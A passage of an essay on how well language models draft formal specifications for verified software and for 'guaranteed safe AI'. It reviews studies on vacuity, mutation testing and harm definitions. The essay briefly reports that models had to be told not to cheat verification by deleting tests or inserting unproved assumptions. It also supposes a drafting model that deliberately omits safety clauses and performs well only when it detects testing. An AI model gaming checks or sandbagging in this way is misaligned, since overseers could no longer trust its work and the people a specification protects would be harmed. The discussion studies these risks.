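The classification is rough. Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 test cases and sorted it by how often it accepted wrong outputs. When people classified 50 specifications from each model by hand, they agreed moderately with the automatic labels (Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). GPT-5.5 tends to write elaborate specifications that the automatic check couldn't handle, so its rate of correct drafts is probably higher than 26 per cent. But the criteria for "correct" don't count how often a specification rejects right answers, so one that rejected every output would have counted as correct.

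Wang and colleagues also tried a repair loop designed for this problem. The model first worked out the contract from the requirement alone, then revised it using Frama-C's messages. A language model acting as judge could end the loop even if verification was still failing. The loop raised the successes on correct programs from 277 to 364 out of 1,500, and the number of correct specifications on incorrect programs from 676 to 799 out of 2,709. But on the incorrect programs, GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse, and the numbers of wrong, misled and weak specifications did not fall steadily. The loop also relies on the judge, itself a learned system, to tell a faulty program from a faulty specification.

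In another comparison, the models used HoarePrompt, in which a language model reasons through the program step by step in ordinary language and then judges whether it meets the requirement. On a subset of the problems, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5 per cent of the correct programs this way and 6.4 per cent of the incorrect ones. Formal verification against the contracts it drafted accepted 25 per cent of the correct programs and just under 4 per cent of the incorrect ones. For all three models, an informal "yes" was stronger evidence of correctness than a formal proof against a drafted contract, because too many of the proofs, though valid, were about the wrong statement.

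Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, so the models might do better with it on. But contest problems also have more exact requirements than most industrial software, so no one has to guess what the organizers wanted.

### Correct programs with tests

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers took 110 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and removed all the contracts, invariants and proof hints that experts had written. They kept the code, a comment stating the requirement, and the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then worked in parallel to write replacements, using the verifier's messages as feedback. They succeeded on the first attempt for 47 per cent of the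 programs, and within eight attempts for 108 of the 110. Faria and colleagues compared the resulting contracts with the experts' by hand and judged 106 of the 110 logically equivalent.

The tests keep the model from succeeding by weakening its specification, because Dafny checks each test against a method's contract and ignores its body. Suppose a method should return a position at which some number occurs in a list, or −1 if the number is absent. One test searches for 2 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 and asserts that the answer is 1, counting positions from zero. If the postcondition is too weak to imply that answer, the test fails, even if the code meets the postcondition. In 7 of the 165 failed attempts that Faria and colleagues examined, the code verified and only the tests exposed the weak specification.

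Ordinary tests are worse at catching a specification that requires too much. The requirement for the search allows any position where the number occurs, but one draft required the first position, which is the one the code returns. In all four programs where the drafted contract differed from the experts' contract, the draft matched the code instead of the requirement. One postcondition was too strong, and three preconditions allowed inputs that the requirement excludes. Faria and colleagues then added negative tests, which are claims that should not be provable from the contract. When one of these claims could be proved, they passed the error back to Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all four contracts.

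They also had to instruct the models not to cheat by inserting unproved assumptions, turning off the check that a program eventually stops, or deleting tests. They still recommend that people inspect the results.

Some of the difference between this result and that of Wang and colleagues comes from the tasks. The Dafny programs are mostly short exercises, 85 of them adapted from one widely used benchmark, and Dafny is easier to verify than C. The models also had up to ten attempts. But all of these programs were correct, so a model that fitted its contract to the code usually arrived at the right contract. Both experiments are consistent with models tending to write contracts that follow the code.

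The tests gave the models a second source of information, besides the program, about what people wanted. Guaranteed safe AI could use something similar. Before anyone drafts a specification for a power grid, the grid's operators could write down verdicts on particular scenarios, for example that cutting power to a hospital for an hour is unacceptable. A draft that permitted this would fail. However, people would have to write the verdicts themselves, and the tests would cover only the scenarios they had thought of.

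### Telling a bad specification from a weak prover

A proof can fail because of the prover rather than the specification, so the share of verified drafts is a poor measure of their quality. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced proofs about whole programs with much easier proofs about single cases. A successful proof shows that the specification accepts the case, because the proof checker would have rejected a false proof, but a failed attempt is inconclusive by itself.

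One problem used by Yang and colleagues asks for a list in which the elements at every third position are sorted and the others stay where they are. A good specification has three clauses: the output contains the same elements as the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the elements at every third position are in order. Without the first clause, a program could put zeros at every third position and still satisfy the specification. To find such gaps, they collected inputs with correct outputs for each problem, 756 on average, and ten wrong outputs made by introducing errors into a correct program. A language model then tried to prove in the proof assistant Rocq that the draft specification accepts each of these outputs. A draft passed if the model succeeded for every correct output and for none of the wrong ones.

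Six models wrote specifications for 164 problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, with 46 passes (28 per cent), followed by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus at about 15 per cent each. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last, with 2 passes. Rocq's syntax was the most common obstacle for the weaker models, and only 13 of DeepSeek-V3.1's drafts were well formed.

Some of the 72 per cent of Gemini's specifications that were not proved may still have been correct. Yang and colleagues also wrote specifications for all 164 problems by hand and had experts review them. Gemini, the strongest prover of the six, could prove that the specification accepts all the correct outputs for only 50 of these (30 per cent). The best drafting model therefore scored nearly as high as the human authors, and the difficulty of the proofs probably limited both scores.

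No draft that accepted all the correct outputs was found to accept a wrong one. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that passing specifications are usually precise, at least for simple programs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model tried to prove that a specification accepted a wrong output only if it first judged that it did, so any gap it overlooked went untested. Only 31 per cent of the specifications that passed every check were proved equivalent to the handwritten ones.

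CLEVER, an earlier benchmark, is stricter but less informative. It asks a model for a specification, a program, and proofs that connect them with a hidden reference specification. Yang and colleagues report that models succeed on 0.6 per cent of its problems, which is too few to tell the models apart. Every known way to measure the share of faithful specifications depends heavily on the prover, the tests or the judgement of the people doing the comparison.

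### Only the user knows the intent

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the key challenge for reliable AI-written software is turning what people informally want into specifications that a machine can check. He sees the bottleneck as finding out whether a specification is right. Tests can check code, he writes, but "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

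His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another, who wants every repeated number gone, expects 1, 3, 4. A language model typically chooses the first reading without mentioning the second. Either reading makes a good postcondition, so checking the code against it would not reveal that the user meant the other one.

Experts also miss errors. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. But it did not require the result to contain all the common elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Automated testing found this error and other specifications in the same collection that the reviewers had mislabelled. The Dafny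 experiment used expert specifications as its standard, and those may contain errors too.

Lahiri reports some success with TiCoder, a system he and colleagues built that asks users questions to check what they meant. It generates several candidate programs from one request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user one such input with a proposed output and asks whether that output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could help by producing cases in which two candidate specifications differ. However, if all of TiCoder's candidate programs reflect the same misreading of the request, the user never gets the question that would reveal it.

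Language models have also done well where an agreed written standard exists. The 3DGen system translated the prose standards for 20 network protocol formats into a formal language, and a compiler then produced verified programs for reading the data. But most of the results Lahiri cites come from small, self-contained benchmark problems. He lists real software, with its side effects and many interacting parts, among the open problems, and asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

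### Systems without a natural specification

Lahiri's programme assumes that users have a definite intent that can be formalized. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that sells formal verification, doubts that they usually do. His 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist* distinguishes work that is only expensive from work that nobody knows how to do. Verifying the widely used compiler GCC would be expensive, but researchers have already built a smaller verified compiler. To verify a web browser, someone would first have to define formally what a web browser is, and Dodds suspects that no precise, coherent definition exists.

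He thinks useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe a system with a clear boundary, they change little when the system changes, and its designers and users agree on them. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) fit this description and are also where formal verification has succeeded. Most other systems grew piece by piece. When he asks clients for a specification, he may get two slides or 7,000 pages of prose. When he asks whether some unusual behaviour should be allowed, they often say they have never thought about it.

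Galois spent several years formalizing PDF for DARPA, the US defence research agency, but the resulting specification matches neither what PDF reader programs do nor any agreement about what they should do. PDF has a maintained standard and a great many working programs, but many real files break the standard. Each reader program repairs them in its own way, because users blame the program when a file won't open. 3DGen's protocol formats also have published standards, so the difference between the two cases seems to be whether the people who use the format follow its standard.

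If proofs become easy to produce, Dodds expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want". In guaranteed safe AI, this problem applies to G, the set of behaviours that people would accept. If people have no settled view about a large class of cases, G has no definite boundary there, and no drafting model can match it, however well it generalizes. Level 7 of the scale assumes that G has a definite boundary everywhere.

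Safety specifications have an advantage over the complete specifications that Dodds mostly discusses, because they need to rule out only some behaviours. Dodds's own example is the compiler for the Rust programming language, which guarantees that safe Rust programs have no memory errors without specifying what else they do. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can formally specify that a self-driving car as a whole must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally specify what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly.

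The size of this advantage depends on the property being specified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow cases, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Experts can write that specification as a list and debate each entry. A ban on harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to write, because whether advice harms someone depends on their circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

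## Finding specifications that are empty or too weak

Software can find some defects in a specification without information about what its writers intended. For example, a rule that every possible controller satisfies provides no protection. Computer scientists have proposed testing formal specifications since at least 1985, and researchers now apply the same methods to specifications drafted by language models.

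### Four defective versions of the tank rule

The water tank's controller opens the drain when the level is 90 or above, and the rule is that the level never exceeds 95. A drafting model might write one of these instead:

- **Vacuous:** "If the sensor reads above 100, the drain is open." The tank holds only 100 units and the sensor cannot read more than that, so the condition never arises. Every controller satisfies the rule, including one that never opens the drain.
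- **Underspecified, or weak:** "The level is at most 95 on the hour." A controller could let the tank overflow at twenty past and lower the level again before the next hour.
- **Overly strong:** "The level never exceeds 92." The original controller is safe but breaks this rule, because a level just under 90 can rise to almost 95 before the next reading.
- **Contradictory:** "The drain is open whenever the level is 90 or above, and shut whenever it is below 92." No controller can comply at a level of 91.

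Engineers discover an overly strong or contradictory rule when its proof fails. An empty or weak rule is more dangerous because its proof succeeds, often with less effort than proving an adequate rule would take.

Contradictions among the assumptions are also dangerous. Suppose one file of the world model limits the inflow to 5 units a minute, while another, written for the storm season, sets it at 9 or more. No inflow meets both, so M, the set of behaviours the model allows, is empty. The empty set is a subset of every S, so the proof condition M ⊆ S holds for any rule and any controller. The proof checker would accept a proof that the tank never overflows and a proof that it always overflows.

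These defects have reached software that handles money. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, that was verified and already in use when its developer, Notional Finance, found a double-spending flaw in it in January 2022. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so the proof succeeded despite the flaw, and manual inspection had missed it.

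### Checking for vacuity

Hardware engineers ran into this problem early because they used model checking, in which a program explores every reachable state of a model and either confirms a formula or returns a run that violates it. The program confirms a vacuous formula just as it confirms a useful one. In the 1990s Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

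Beer's team had a check for a restricted class of formulas, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later gave a more general definition. A formula φ holds vacuously in a model if some part ψ of it makes no difference, so that φ would still hold whatever one put in ψ's place. A program can't try every replacement. But for a single occurrence of ψ, it only has to try the replacement that makes φ hardest to satisfy, which is either "true" or "false". This gives a simple algorithm:

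1. Run the model checker on φ. If φ fails, there is an ordinary error to fix first.
2. Choose a part ψ. Replace it with "false" if making ψ true helps to satisfy φ, and with "true" if making ψ true makes φ harder to satisfy.
3. Run the model checker on the new formula. If it holds, ψ made no difference and φ passed vacuously.
4. If it fails, keep the run that the model checker returns. It is an example of φ holding for a real reason.
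5. Repeat with the other parts of φ.

Replacing "the drain is open" with "false" in the rule "if the sensor reads above 100, the drain is open" gives "the sensor never reads above 100". This is true in the model, so the original rule is vacuous. The same replacement in "if the sensor reads 90 or above, the drain is open" gives "the sensor never reads 90 or above". This is false in the model, and the model checker returns a run in which the level reaches 90, so this rule is not vacuous.

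The check can also expose the weak rule about the hour. Replacing "it is on the hour" with "true" gives "the level is at most 95 at all times". The original controller satisfies this stronger formula, so engineers learn that they could have required more. But if the controller lets the tank overflow between hours, the stronger formula fails and the check reports nothing, so it misses the weakness that allowed the overflow.

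A vacuous pass can also point to a gap in the world model. Suppose an engineer adds the rule "if the inflow exceeds 5 units a minute, an alarm sounds". The rule passes vacuously because the inflow in the model never gets that high, and the engineer discovers that the model leaves out storms.

Some vacuous passes are welcome. The rule "if the level exceeds 95, an alarm sounds" passes vacuously when the controller never lets the level exceed 95, and the rule is still worth keeping. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also need slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

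A more direct check for contradictory assumptions is to use a solver to search for one situation that meets all of them. If none exists, every proof that rests on them is worthless. A single dry day that meets the assumptions would pass this check, so engineers should also search for the situations that matter to them, such as a nearly full tank with the inflow at its maximum.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a check. Houdini, a tool older than language models, fills templates to produce many candidate annotations for a program and deletes every one that the verifier refutes. The verifier takes preconditions as given and so never refutes them, which lets contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest verification rate in the comparison, 94 per cent on 120 Java methods, against 68 per cent for the best language-model set-up. But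 in 91 per cent of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input tested.

### Changing the program

Mutation testing began as a way to judge a set of software tests. The tester makes small errors in a program on purpose and counts how many of them the tests detect. With a verifier in place of the tests, the same procedure measures a specification:

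1. Take a program that meets its specification and make one small change, such as replacing a number or reversing a comparison.
2. Ask the verifier whether the changed program still meets the specification.
3. If it doesn't, the specification covers what the change affected.
4. If it does, either the change is harmless or the specification has a gap, and a person has to find out which.

Suppose a drafting model wrote this rule for the tank: "At the end of every minute in which the drain was open, the level is at most 95." It sounds reasonable, and the original controller satisfies it because the level is at most 92 after any such minute. Here are six changes to the controller, each tested against this draft and against the original rule that the level never exceeds 95.

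| Change to the controller | What can happen | Drafted rule | Original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drain at 92 instead of 90 | Level reaches almost 97 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Opens the drain at 95 instead of 90 | Level reaches almost 100 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Opens the drain above 90 instead of at 90 or above | Level reaches 95 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Opens the drain below 90 and shuts it at 90 or above | Tank overflows | Accepts | Rejects |
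| Never opens the drain | Tank overflows | Accepts | Rejects |
| Never shuts the drain | Tank runs empty | Accepts | Accepts |

After the change to 92, a level just under 92 rises to almost 97 while the drain is shut. In the next minute the drain is open, and the level falls by at least 3, to below 94. The drafted rule applies only to this final level, so the verifier accepts the controller.

The drafted rule rejects one of the six changes. It accepts three that the original rule rejects, and all three let the level pass 95 while the drain is shut. It accepts these because of the words "in which the drain was open". Without those words, the drafted rule is as strong as the original.

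The original rule still accepts two changes. Opening the drain only above 90 is harmless, because a level of exactly 90 rises to at most 95. Never shutting the drain empties the tank, which the fire service would object to. The score of four out of six counts both changes the same way, so it doesn't show that the original rule also needs a lower limit.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied this method to 794 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The tool makes 40 kinds of change, some modelled on errors that programmers had corrected in public Dafny projects. Amaral examined some of the changes that the specifications had failed to detect and found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code. A person had to read each case, because no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

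### Changing the specification

Goldweber and colleagues change the specification and leave the program alone. Specifications are shorter than programs, and a solver can often tell whether one version is stronger than another, which allows their tool to filter out useless changes. IronSpec also works on Dafny programs and needs a finished proof to start from. For a postcondition it goes through these steps:

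1. Make one small change to the specification, for example by turning "at most" into "less than" or negating a condition.
2. Discard the new version if the old one implies it. The program is then bound to meet it, and the tester would learn nothing.
3. Discard the new version if the change has made it vacuous.
4. Run the full proof with the new version, and discard it if the proof fails.
5. Sort the remaining versions by strength and show the tester only the strongest.
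6. The tester looks for a behaviour that the old version allows and the new one forbids, and decides whether it is acceptable.

One change to the drafted tank rule replaces "open" with "shut", which gives "at the end of every minute in which the drain was shut, the level is at most 95". The draft doesn't imply this new rule. The new rule isn't vacuous, because the drain is shut in some minutes, and the original controller satisfies it. So the new rule reaches the tester, who sees that the draft allows the level to pass 95 with the drain shut.

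This result depends on the controller doing better than its specification requires. If the controller opens the drain at 92, the new version fails in step 4, and the tester never sees the most useful hint. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty program can hide a faulty specification in this way, but they call the case rare. In their trials with planted errors, IronSpec still gave useful hints when the program was faulty too. The case may be more common in guaranteed safe AI, because training rewards a controller for doing its task well within the specification, which can mean using whatever room the specification leaves.

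Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications. Across these, 61 changed versions survived all the steps, and they judged 13 of them to be false alarms. Hints from the other 48 helped them find errors in two verified systems. One was daisy-nfsd, a file server whose specification for two operations would have allowed a server that always returned an error. For the largest systems, one round took up to about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers.

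### Coverage and worked cases

A simpler tool in IronSpec measures coverage, meaning how much of a program's input and output the specification constrains. It reads the text of the contract without running a verifier. It gives its strongest warning if the postconditions don't depend on any input or don't constrain any output, and a milder one if they constrain only part of the output. The tool has about 300 lines of code, and it led Goldweber and colleagues to five of the ten specification errors they found in six real systems.

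Two of the five were in a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The contract for its main encryption method constrained so little of the output that a method returning a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. The library encrypted correctly, but the proof would not have prevented a later version from returning only the zero byte.

Coverage is a crude measure because it shows only that a clause mentions a quantity. For example, "The level never exceeds 95" mentions the level but allows the tank to be empty.

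A tester can find such a gap by writing down a case and stating whether the specification should accept it. In IronSpec, each case is a small proof. A common mistake in specifying a method that sorts lists is to require only that the output be in order. A tester could pair the input 42, 1, 500 with the output 42, 500, which is in order but is missing a number. The tester first tries to prove that the specification rejects this output. The proof fails, but that might only mean that the verifier needs help. The tester then tries to prove that the specification accepts the output. This proof succeeds, so the specification is certainly wrong about the case.

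Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for five small specifications in which they had planted errors, and the proofs exposed all the errors. The test was easy because the people who chose the cases already knew the errors. Faria and colleagues used the same principle when they added claims that a drafted contract should not imply.

The method also found errors in a verified protocol called QBFT, which computers in a blockchain network use to agree on new blocks even if some of them are hostile. Its proof assumes a description of what a hostile computer can do, which is in effect a small world model. Goldweber and colleagues wrote cases based on their own understanding of such attacks and found two errors in this description. It prevented a hostile computer from passing on certain signatures it had received, which a real attacker could easily do. It also allowed a hostile computer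 to use honest computers' signatures that it had never received, which cryptography is supposed to rule out. They also found that a function for creating new blocks was underspecified.

The proof had succeeded because the errors compensated for one another. When Goldweber and colleagues allowed the hostile computer to forward the signatures, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a violation of the safety property, which the protocol's authors confirmed. Correcting one error in a model can make a valid proof impossible, so training a drafting model on successful proofs would have favored leaving the error in place.

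Property-based testing, used by the testing tool Hypothesis, can generate many of the cases automatically and check whether a general property holds for each. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* applies it to specifications in Lean. The technique flagged about 10 per cent of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as underspecified. The benchmark writers presumably took care over them, so the problem isn't limited to AI drafts.

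### Spec-Harness and the trouble with a single score

Mutation scores have become a common way to grade AI-written specifications. FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java methods, changes a method in many small ways and reports the fraction of the changed versions that fail verification. Misu and colleagues object that this number is hard to act on. They illustrate the problem with a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character as it is. A language model wrote a contract for it with two faults:

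- The postcondition is too weak. It requires a lower-case letter to become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q", and it places no limit on the result for other characters.
- The precondition is too strong. It excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

FormalBench's score for this contract is 0.36. An empty contract scores 0.09 and an exact one 0.94, so the score ranks the three correctly. But correcting the precondition raises the score only to 0.39, and the score doesn't indicate which clause to change or in which direction. The empty contract scores above 0 because the verifier could not prove a routine range check in some of the changed methods. No contract can reach 1 because two of the 33 changed methods behave the same as the original.

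In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27 per cent of the failures that the score counted as detections came from a postcondition that rejected the changed method. Timeouts made up 32 per cent and other verification failures the rest. The score is also undefined for a specification that doesn't verify, and in FormalBench's own results one model had a perfect score while producing verified specifications for 0.1 per cent of the methods.

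Misu and colleagues replace it with four scores:

| Score | Cases it uses | Meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Inputs with their correct outputs | The postcondition rejects right answers |
| Postcondition completeness | The same inputs with altered outputs | The postcondition accepts wrong answers |
| Precondition correctness | Inputs that the method handles | The precondition excludes valid inputs |
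| Precondition completeness | Inputs on which the method fails | The precondition lets bad inputs through |

For each case, Spec-Harness removes the method body and inserts the concrete input and output. It then runs the verifier to attempt two proofs, one that the clause accepts the case and one that the clause rejects it. If neither succeeds within five minutes, the case doesn't count. An altered output is a nearby wrong answer. For an integer, this means adding or subtracting 1 or 2, or replacing the number with 0.

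Misu and colleagues applied the four scores to 14,936 specifications that six language models and two older tools had written for 782 Java methods, all of which had passed the verifier. Of these specifications, 22.7 per cent had no postcondition, and in 5.6 per cent the model had altered the program it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6 per cent got at least three quarters of the cases right on both postcondition scores. Some of the models were several generations old, so current ones may do better, but the experiment shows that passing the verifier is weak evidence that a specification is good.

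The four scores are better for diagnosing a specification's problems than for ranking specifications. Two PhD students rated 100 of the specifications by hand, and Spec-Harness matched their verdict on 67. On the 55 of these that have a FormalBench score, that older score correlated more strongly with the students' completeness ratings (0.72) than Spec-Harness did (0.45).

Diagnosis can help an AI agent revise its own draft. Misu and colleagues tested three coding agents with a verifier alone and then with Spec-Harness as well. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of methods whose specification verified and passed the three-quarters threshold rose from 60 to 75 per cent on one benchmark and from 25 to 41 per cent on the other, measured on cases the agent had not seen. The other two agents gained less, and in three of the six comparisons the gain could have been chance. Stronger specifications are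 also harder to prove. When Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, used Spec-Harness, the share of methods it verified on the second benchmark fell from 68 to 45 per cent.

Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, trained models to reject faulty programs by inserting checks inside them. They used only example checks that held in correct runs and failed in most faulty ones. Before training, a typical weak check was that the length of a list is at least zero, which is true of every list. The largest model's checks rejected 26 per cent of the relevant faulty programs before training and 68 per cent after it. The researchers note that this measures success only against the faulty programs they had, not against all possible bugs. They trained on one-line errors, so a model could learn to catch such errors and still miss a requirement that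 the whole program ignores.

### Omissions that pass every test

Spec-Harness gets the right answers by running a reference program that is assumed to be correct. If the program were faulty, a specification that copied the fault would score well, and a faithful one would score badly. The misled specifications that Wang and colleagues found had copied faults this way. A new controller for a power grid has no reference program, so people would have to supply the right answers.

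All these methods compare a specification with other formal objects (a model, a program, or altered versions of either) or with cases that somebody supplied. They take account of G, the set of behaviours that people would accept, only through those cases and through the person who decides whether a hint matters. Goldweber and colleagues write that "human intuition is always the final oracle".

A program can usually find defects that are visible in the formal objects themselves without being told what the specification is for. These include a missing postcondition, an unconstrained output, dependence on a condition that never arises in the model, and contradictory assumptions. The checks take little computation compared with proof search, so a gatekeeper workflow could run them on every draft before an auditor sees it. A program detects a clause that is too weak or too strong only if a test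 case or mutation happens to expose the problem.

A wrong number is harder to find. Engineers can vary the tank's assumed inflow and learn that the guarantee depends on it, but they can't tell whether 5 is right by comparing the model with the rule.

These methods also cannot find a problem that the model has no way to represent. Suppose that the tank's drain empties onto a road, and the road floods whenever the drain stays open for ten minutes. The model contains a level, an inflow and a drain, but no road, so every altered controller and every altered rule involves only those three quantities. If the people who wrote the test cases forgot the road too, a rule that ignores it would pass all of these checks with a perfect score.

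## Whether a specification inherits the values of the model that drafted it

A drafting model could leave the flooded road out of the tank's specification by mistake, or because training had given it a tendency to overlook the people who use that road. The text would be the same either way and would get the same score on the software checks. But a tendency would show up again in other specifications where similar people had something to lose.

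### From one request to one formula

The argument that a specification inherits its drafter's values has four steps:

1. Many formal statements fit one informal request. "Keep the tank safe" fits a limit of 95 at all times, the same limit plus a reserve for fires, and a ceiling on the number of people whom the water injures.
2. The request doesn't determine which statement to write, so the drafting model does.
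3. In cases unlike its training examples, the model's choice depends on its value generalization, meaning the way in which the goals and judgements it acquired in training extend to new cases.
4. Reviewers read the statement that the model wrote. They usually don't see the statements that it could have written instead.

If all this is right, people can approve a specification containing judgements that only the model made, and the proof will then guarantee that the controller follows them. "Values" here need only mean a steady tendency to write one sort of clause instead of another, not a conscious wish.

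Requests are ambiguous, and even a request to remove duplicates from a list has two readings. Values have little to do with the choice between readings when the task is sorting a list, but when the task is to define harm, the choice determines whose losses count and how much. Reviewers could also see more of the alternatives than they do now. Ammann wants auditing tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, though if the drafting model supplies these, it may omit the same things again.

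ARIA has acknowledged a version of the problem. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (ARIA, 2024) lists criteria for choosing early applications. One is that there should either be no reason to expect language models distilled from internet text to introduce systemic bias, or be a plan for dealing with it. According to a footnote, even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and in an area such as crime, both the parameters and the structure "can encode bias in hard-to-notice ways". The footnote is about world models, but specifications also have free parameters.

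### Random error, systematic bias and deliberate omission

The remedy for an important omission in a draft depends on its cause. Suppose a model omits the tank's fire reserve from one draft in five, at random. An engineer who compares five independent drafts will almost certainly find the omission, because the chance that all five lack the reserve is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

If the texts the model learned from discuss water tanks only as a flood hazard, all five drafts will lack the reserve, and comparing them will not reveal the omission. This kind of systematic bias requires no bad intent. Drafted contracts already show one such bias, because they tend to follow the code even where it departs from the requirement. Researchers could measure that tendency because they had programs with known faults. To measure a bias in judgements about harm, they would need a set of cases on which people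 had already agreed.

A deliberate omission would be harder still to find. The model would have the information that the reserve matters but would leave the reserve out because the gap served some goal. Unlike ordinary errors, which fall in many places, including where reviewers look, a deliberate omission would fall where they were least likely to look. The model might also write a perfect draft whenever it had signs that someone was testing it, so a benchmark error rate would reveal little about the risk. The experiments on drafted contracts counted errors of every origin together and could not have distinguished deliberate ones.

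### Which controllers pass ARIA's harm formula

Dalrymple's formula for harm compares the AI controller with doing nothing and sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The drafting model's definitions of "harmed" and "DoNothing" affect which controllers pass.

Suppose that an overflow of the water tank injures people in the street below. If the tank is empty when a fire breaks out in the upper town, the fire injures someone there. A fire breaks out in 1 year out of 100. An engineer has three controllers to judge over a year:

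- The balanced controller keeps the tank neither too full nor too empty. The chance that it lets the tank overflow, or has it empty during a fire, is about 1 in a million.
- The full-tank controller keeps as much water as possible for fires and opens the drain only at the last moment. It lets the tank overflow in 1 year out of 50.
- The empty-tank controller never shuts the drain. The tank never overflows, and it is empty during every fire.

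| Meaning of "harmed" | Meaning of "DoNothing" | Balanced | Full-tank | Empty-tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured | The drain stays shut | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Injured | The drain stays open | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Injured | The present human operator carries on, and nobody gets hurt | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Injured, or loses crops | The drain stays shut | Fails | Fails | Fails |

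If doing nothing means keeping the drain shut all year, the tank is bound to overflow and injure the people in the street. The formula counts only people who would have been unharmed without the controller, so it leaves out the people in the street. The full-tank controller therefore passes, even though it floods them with a probability of 1 in 50, which is 200 times the ceiling. If doing nothing means leaving the drain open, the empty-tank controller passes because it does exactly what the baseline does, although nobody in the upper town has water to put out a fire. The present operator is a better baseline for this town, but engineers can use it only if they have a good model of how the operator behaves.

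The last line of the table adds a farmer whose field lies under the drain. Each controller opens the drain at some point in the year and ruins crops that would otherwise have survived, so all of them fail, including the one most people would want.

All of these are natural readings of the two words. The formula looks the same in each case, so a reviewer can tell which one the drafting model chose only by reading the definitions. The choice could matter greatly on a power grid. If doing nothing means that nobody balances supply and demand, the grid collapses in the comparison scenario and nearly everyone is harmed. The formula would then permit almost anything the controller did to them.

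The form of the formula contains further judgements:

- It bounds the chance that at least one person comes to harm, so an accident that injures one person counts the same as an accident that injures a thousand.
- "Harmed" is either true or false. Someone who would have sprained an ankle without the controller, and who dies with it, doesn't count.
- It gives no credit for benefits. A controller that saves a hundred lives and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring somebody else fails.
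- The ceiling applies to whatever period the world model covers. If the model covers one day and engineers renew the certificate every day, the chance of harm over a year could reach 3.6 per cent, assuming that the days are independent.

A definition of harm that drops the comparison with doing nothing still needs some other comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and somebody has to choose it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) prove in *Counterfactual harm* that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened violates basic intuitions in some scenarios. For example, such a definition has trouble distinguishing a doctor whose treatment killed a patient from a doctor whose treatment failed to save one.

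Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a different comparison in an appendix. They give every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and set a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. By this definition, the full-tank controller does cause harm when the street floods, because it could have opened the drain earlier.

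But the drafting model would now have to choose the default. If a dry cellar has utility 1 and a damp cellar 0.8, a controller that leaves a cellar damp causes harm when the default is 0.9 but not when it is 0.7. A model that based the default on usual conditions would set it lower for people whose cellars are often damp, and the specification would then protect them less than their neighbours. Reviewers might see nothing wrong, because the number would accurately reflect the usual condition of those cellars. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that putting it into a complex world model would be a challenge.

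ARIA's later documents narrow the question but do not settle it. Dalrymple's revised thesis uses "Injured" as its example of a predicate. "Injured" is easier to define than "Harmed" but leaves out people who lose their homes or savings. The May 2026 thesis still uses a comparison with doing nothing as its example of a specification.

### The case for relying on drafts anyway

Proponents can accept that drafting models have tendencies and still think the danger is manageable. Their best argument is that people can question a written specification, just as they can a written world model. Dalrymple and colleagues think this makes democratic oversight easier. They compare it with other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the assumptions behind their safety claims and regulators can challenge those assumptions.

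This helps when the specification contains a bad clause, since a resident who reads that the default is 0.7 can ask why. It helps much less when a clause is missing, because nothing in the text would prompt anyone to ask about the farmer.

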